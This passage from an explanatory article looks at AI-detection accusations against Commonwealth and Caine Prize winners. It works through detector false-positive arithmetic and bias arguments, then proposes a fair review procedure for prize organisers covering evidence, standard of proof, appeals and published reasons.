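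A prize has good reasons to keep the drafts private. They may contain personal material or ideas for other stories, and a hostile reader could treat every clumsy sentence as new evidence. The prize can still publicly describe what it checked.

### What four flags in 75 stories mean

Pangram's argument that something was wrong went beyond the 2026 winners. The company scanned the archive of regional winners since 2012, which contains about 75 stories, five a year for 15 years. It flagged three from 2026 and one from 2025. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of human stories, the expected number of false flags is

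75 × 0.001 = 0.075

The chance of four or more false flags would then be about 1 in 880,000. This assumes that people wrote all the stories, that the 0.1% rate applies to this kind of fiction, and that the errors are independent. The flags are strong evidence that at least one of those assumptions is wrong, but they don't show which. If the Foundation's finding on the three 2026 stories is correct, the software's error rate on them was far above 0.1%, or its errors were not independent.

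The chance that a particular writer is telling the truth depends on the other evidence about the story, including drafts the software never checked, so the 1 in 880,000 figure does not measure it.

A higher error rate would make four flags less surprising. At 2%, the expected number of false flags among the 75 stories is 1.5, and there would be four or more about 6% of the time. But the timing would still be odd at any error rate. If four errors were equally likely to fall on any of the stories, the chance of all four falling on the ten most recent would be about 1 in 5,800.

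AI use could explain the timing, but there are innocent explanations too. The older stories have been online for years, so Pangram may have trained its software on some of them, which would make the software more likely to label them human. The Atlantic's comparison with 25 earlier Caine winners may have the same weakness.

Judges may also favour one style in a given year. If a detector wrongly flagged 20% of human-written stories in that style, it would flag three or more of five such winners about 6% of the time. Editing could have a similar effect if one editor worked on several stories or used software that rewrites sentences. The Atlantic described an earlier dispute in which the writer of the horror novel *Shy Girl* said an editor she had hired for its self-published version had used AI.

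A better test would use new stories written under supervision by writers from the same regions. The detector's developers could not have trained on these stories, and the testers would know who wrote them. A few hundred stories would show whether the error rate was near 20%, but would not be enough to confirm a rate of 0.1%.

### Whether some writers face more suspicion

In Literary Hub's *Whose Language?* (2026), Suyi Davies Okungbowa, a professor of creative writing, argues that the worst consequences of AI accusations have fallen on writers from outside the Global North or from marginalised groups within it. The examples include Nazir and Kundizeza, and two novelists who also denied using AI but fared worse. The Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary award, dropped the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien from its longlist after an investigation, and his publisher cut ties with him.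 The Nigerian author Jerry Falade lost a $2 million book deal.

Okungbowa also asks why people believed Kundizeza only after a forensic review, when he, his peers and the judges had already vouched for the story. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, told NPR that the pattern was racism and had always existed in publishing.

Critics also drew a comparison with the Goncourt. Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner* (2026) links to the site's report that Philippe Jaenada, a day after winning that award, admitted using AI, which led to questions about double standards. The cases may not be equivalent, since using AI for research is very different from having it write a chapter.

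Defenders of the accusations reply that the software analyzes only the text, not who wrote it. The best-known study of bias against second-language writers predates Pangram, and NPR reports that most studies of Pangram have found no false positives on non-native English writing. Longreads notes that Vara used the Commonwealth archive as an informal test of the bias theory. Unpublished's *The Real Scandal Isn’t That AI Wrote a Prize-Winning Story* concedes that the four flags prove nothing on their own, but argues that they are harder to attribute to a misreading of non-western styles.

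That reply is reasonable but limited. Many Caribbean and African authors are not second-language writers, and the results of a test on students' essays may not apply to literary fiction that draws on Trinidadian speech. The archive would be better evidence if Pangram could show that it had not trained on the older stories.

Even a detector that worked equally well for everyone could be used unfairly. Suppose two groups each have 100 prizewinners, five of whom used AI. If critics scan 80 winners from the first group and 20 from the second, they will expose about four AI users in the first group and one in the second, even with a perfect detector. The first group will look four times as dishonest. Nobody seems to have counted how often people scan the winners of different prizes, so it's hard to say how much of the pattern comes from uneven scanning.

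The prizes also affect who appears in the headlines. The Caine Prize is for African writing, so any accusation against its winner will involve an African writer or one of African descent. The accused Commonwealth winners included one from Malta, which is in the Canada and Europe region but is also a former British colony. Some of the harshest criticism of Nazir's story came from the Caribbean. The Trinidadian novelist Kevin Jared Hosein, a former regional winner, told Global Voices that its metaphors did nothing for the characters, and was angry that the Foundation stood by Nazir. He spoke before the review cleared Nazir, and a weak metaphor is not evidence of AI use.

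Another argument, from the critic Lina Abushouk (quoted in Global Voices), is that literary institutions have rewarded such a predictable kind of "authentic" postcolonial prose that a language model can now reproduce it. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, tested this claim by rereading every regional winner since 2012. Kejera had a personal stake in the answer, having been shortlisted in 2020. The stories often had little plot, expressed longing for distant relatives and got to the point quickly, perhaps because busy first readers prefer that. But they ranged from a Kafka-like tale of imprisonment to science fiction, and Kejera concluded that they hardly followed a formula.

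Vara's article offered stereotypes about African life as further evidence against Kundizeza's story, but people were writing stereotypes long before chatbots existed. A reader who doesn't know Harare may also mistake an accurate detail for a stereotype, so an investigator should get advice from someone who knows the place.

Suspicion can also change how people write. In Global Voices, a secondary school student in Trinidad described making deliberate mistakes in her work because her school assumes that a perfect paper is AI-generated, and then losing marks for the mistakes.

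### Starting a review

Both reviews in 2026 took about a month, a realistic target for a small prize. The timetable below gives the writer two weeks to find old files.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The office records the complaint and saves the exact file that the judges read |
| 1–3 | A staff member checks whether the complaint, if true, would mean a breach of the rules |
| 4 | The writer receives the complaint and a request for evidence |
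| 18 | The writer's reply is due |
| 19–28 | An independent examiner reviews the evidence and interviews the writer |
| 30 | The organiser sends the writer a decision with reasons |
| 44 | The deadline for an appeal passes |

Anyone should be able to complain, including readers and rival entrants. The office should ask for the complainant's name, which it can keep private, and for the passages and the rule in question. It can also open a review itself if anonymous posts contain something specific, such as a chatbot's reply left in the text. A detector score should lead to a first check. If that check resolves the question, the score should not be enough for a full review.

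The office should first establish which version of the story the complainant scanned. If it was an edited version, as DeMicoli says of his own story, the office should look at the original and ask who made the changes. It should also read the writer's declaration.

Before saying anything in public, the organiser should send the writer the whole complaint, any detector report, a list of the evidence that would help, and the name of someone at the prize who can offer support but has no role in the decision. The Commonwealth Foundation spoke of a duty of care towards its winners, many of whom had never had any public attention before. They may need help dealing with journalists as well as finding old files.

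The first public statement should claim very little. Nikon defended its winning microscope video and then disqualified it weeks later, which made the original defence look careless. Something like this would be safer:

> A reader has raised a concern about [title]. The writer denies using AI. We are reviewing the evidence and expect to finish by [date]. The award stands while we do this.

### Collecting and examining the evidence

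The organiser should ask for the original files instead of PDFs or screenshots, which lose most of the metadata. It can also ask for emails, notes and earlier versions from anyone who edited the story. If a version history is in a private online account, the writer can scroll through it on a video call without handing over a password.

A writer who has no drafts should have a chance to explain why. Many people keep only one file and overwrite it, and laptops break. If the rules required finalists to keep drafts, the organiser may treat losing them as a breach of the rules, but should not present that breach as proof that the writer used AI.

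The examiner should be someone who had no part in choosing the winner. Judges can explain what they admired, but they have a reason to defend their choice, and the organiser's staff want to avoid embarrassment. The Caine Prize kept overall control of its review but had an outsider analyse the files. Adding a writer or editor who knows the literary tradition would strengthen this arrangement, because a forensic specialist can date a draft but may not be able to tell whether its changes make sense.

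### How sure the organiser should be

English courts decide most civil disputes on the balance of probabilities, so a claim succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true. An organiser could use the same standard, but might then take prizes from people with a 49% chance of being innocent.

A simple calculation gives a better threshold. Let p be the probability that the writer broke the rules, W the harm of taking an award from an honest writer, and K the harm of leaving it with a dishonest one. Withdrawing the award does less expected harm if

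p × K > (1 − p) × W

which rearranges to

p > W ÷ (W + K)

If wrongly revoking an award is as harmful as wrongly letting it stand, the threshold for revoking it is a 50% probability that the entry broke the rules. The threshold rises to 80% if wrongly revoking the award is four times as harmful, and to 90% if it is nine times as harmful.

After a public award, W is probably much larger than K. A writer who wrongly loses a prize may also lose a publisher and a career, as Kundizeza feared he would. Leaving the award with a cheat also does harm, particularly to the runner-up and to trust in the prize, but that harm is spread more widely. A mistake made before the shortlist comes out harms an honest entrant less, though a private rejection for cheating is still serious.

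No organiser can calculate p precisely. The rules can instead require clear and convincing evidence, a standard American courts use that is higher than the balance of probabilities, and state that a detector score alone cannot meet it. The organiser has the burden of proving the breach.

When the evidence points both ways, the award should stand and the organiser should admit that it could not reach a firm conclusion. Critics may call that weak, but claiming more certainty than the evidence supports would do more damage if new evidence came out later.

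### While the review is open

During the review, the writer should keep the title and the story should stay online, perhaps with a short neutral note, because nobody has yet established that anything is wrong. *Granta* kept the Commonwealth stories on its website while they were under review for much the same reason. The organiser can delay payment unless the writer needs the money for something like travel to the ceremony.

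Finishing the review before the next stage of the contest also helps. The Commonwealth Foundation cleared its regional winners eight days before it named the overall winner, so Nazir did not receive the larger prize during an investigation. If the organiser can't finish in time, it should postpone the announcement instead of quietly passing over the accused finalist.

Sponsors and publishers may want to withdraw as soon as an accusation appears. An organiser can ask them to agree in the partnership contract to wait for the result of the investigation. They could still withdraw afterwards, but the writer would at least have a finding to cite.

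### Appeals and published reasons

The writer should be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the first decision, such as a trustee of another prize. Reasonable grounds would be new evidence, a serious procedural mistake or a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. If the organiser plans to withdraw the award, it should wait until the appeal is over before announcing the decision or promoting the runner-up.

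A complainant should not be able to restart a finished review by submitting the same detector score again. The Caine Prize has declared Kundizeza's case closed, which is fair to him. For future cases, an organiser could agree to reopen a review only for important new evidence, such as a message in which the writer admits using AI.

The published reasons should let a sceptical reader understand what the organiser checked without exposing the drafts. A template could look like this:

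> On [date] we received a concern about [title]. [Name], who had no part in the judging, compared [number] drafts dated from [date] to [date] with the story the judges read. [Name] also interviewed the writer and checked the dates against [emails or other records]. The drafts show [brief description of how the story changed]. We could not check [any gaps]. We found [a breach / no breach / too little evidence to decide], and the award [stands / no longer stands].

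The writer should see the text a few days before publication and be able to correct factual errors or ask the organiser to remove private details. The organiser should then send it to everyone who reported on the accusation, since many readers will have seen only the original headline.
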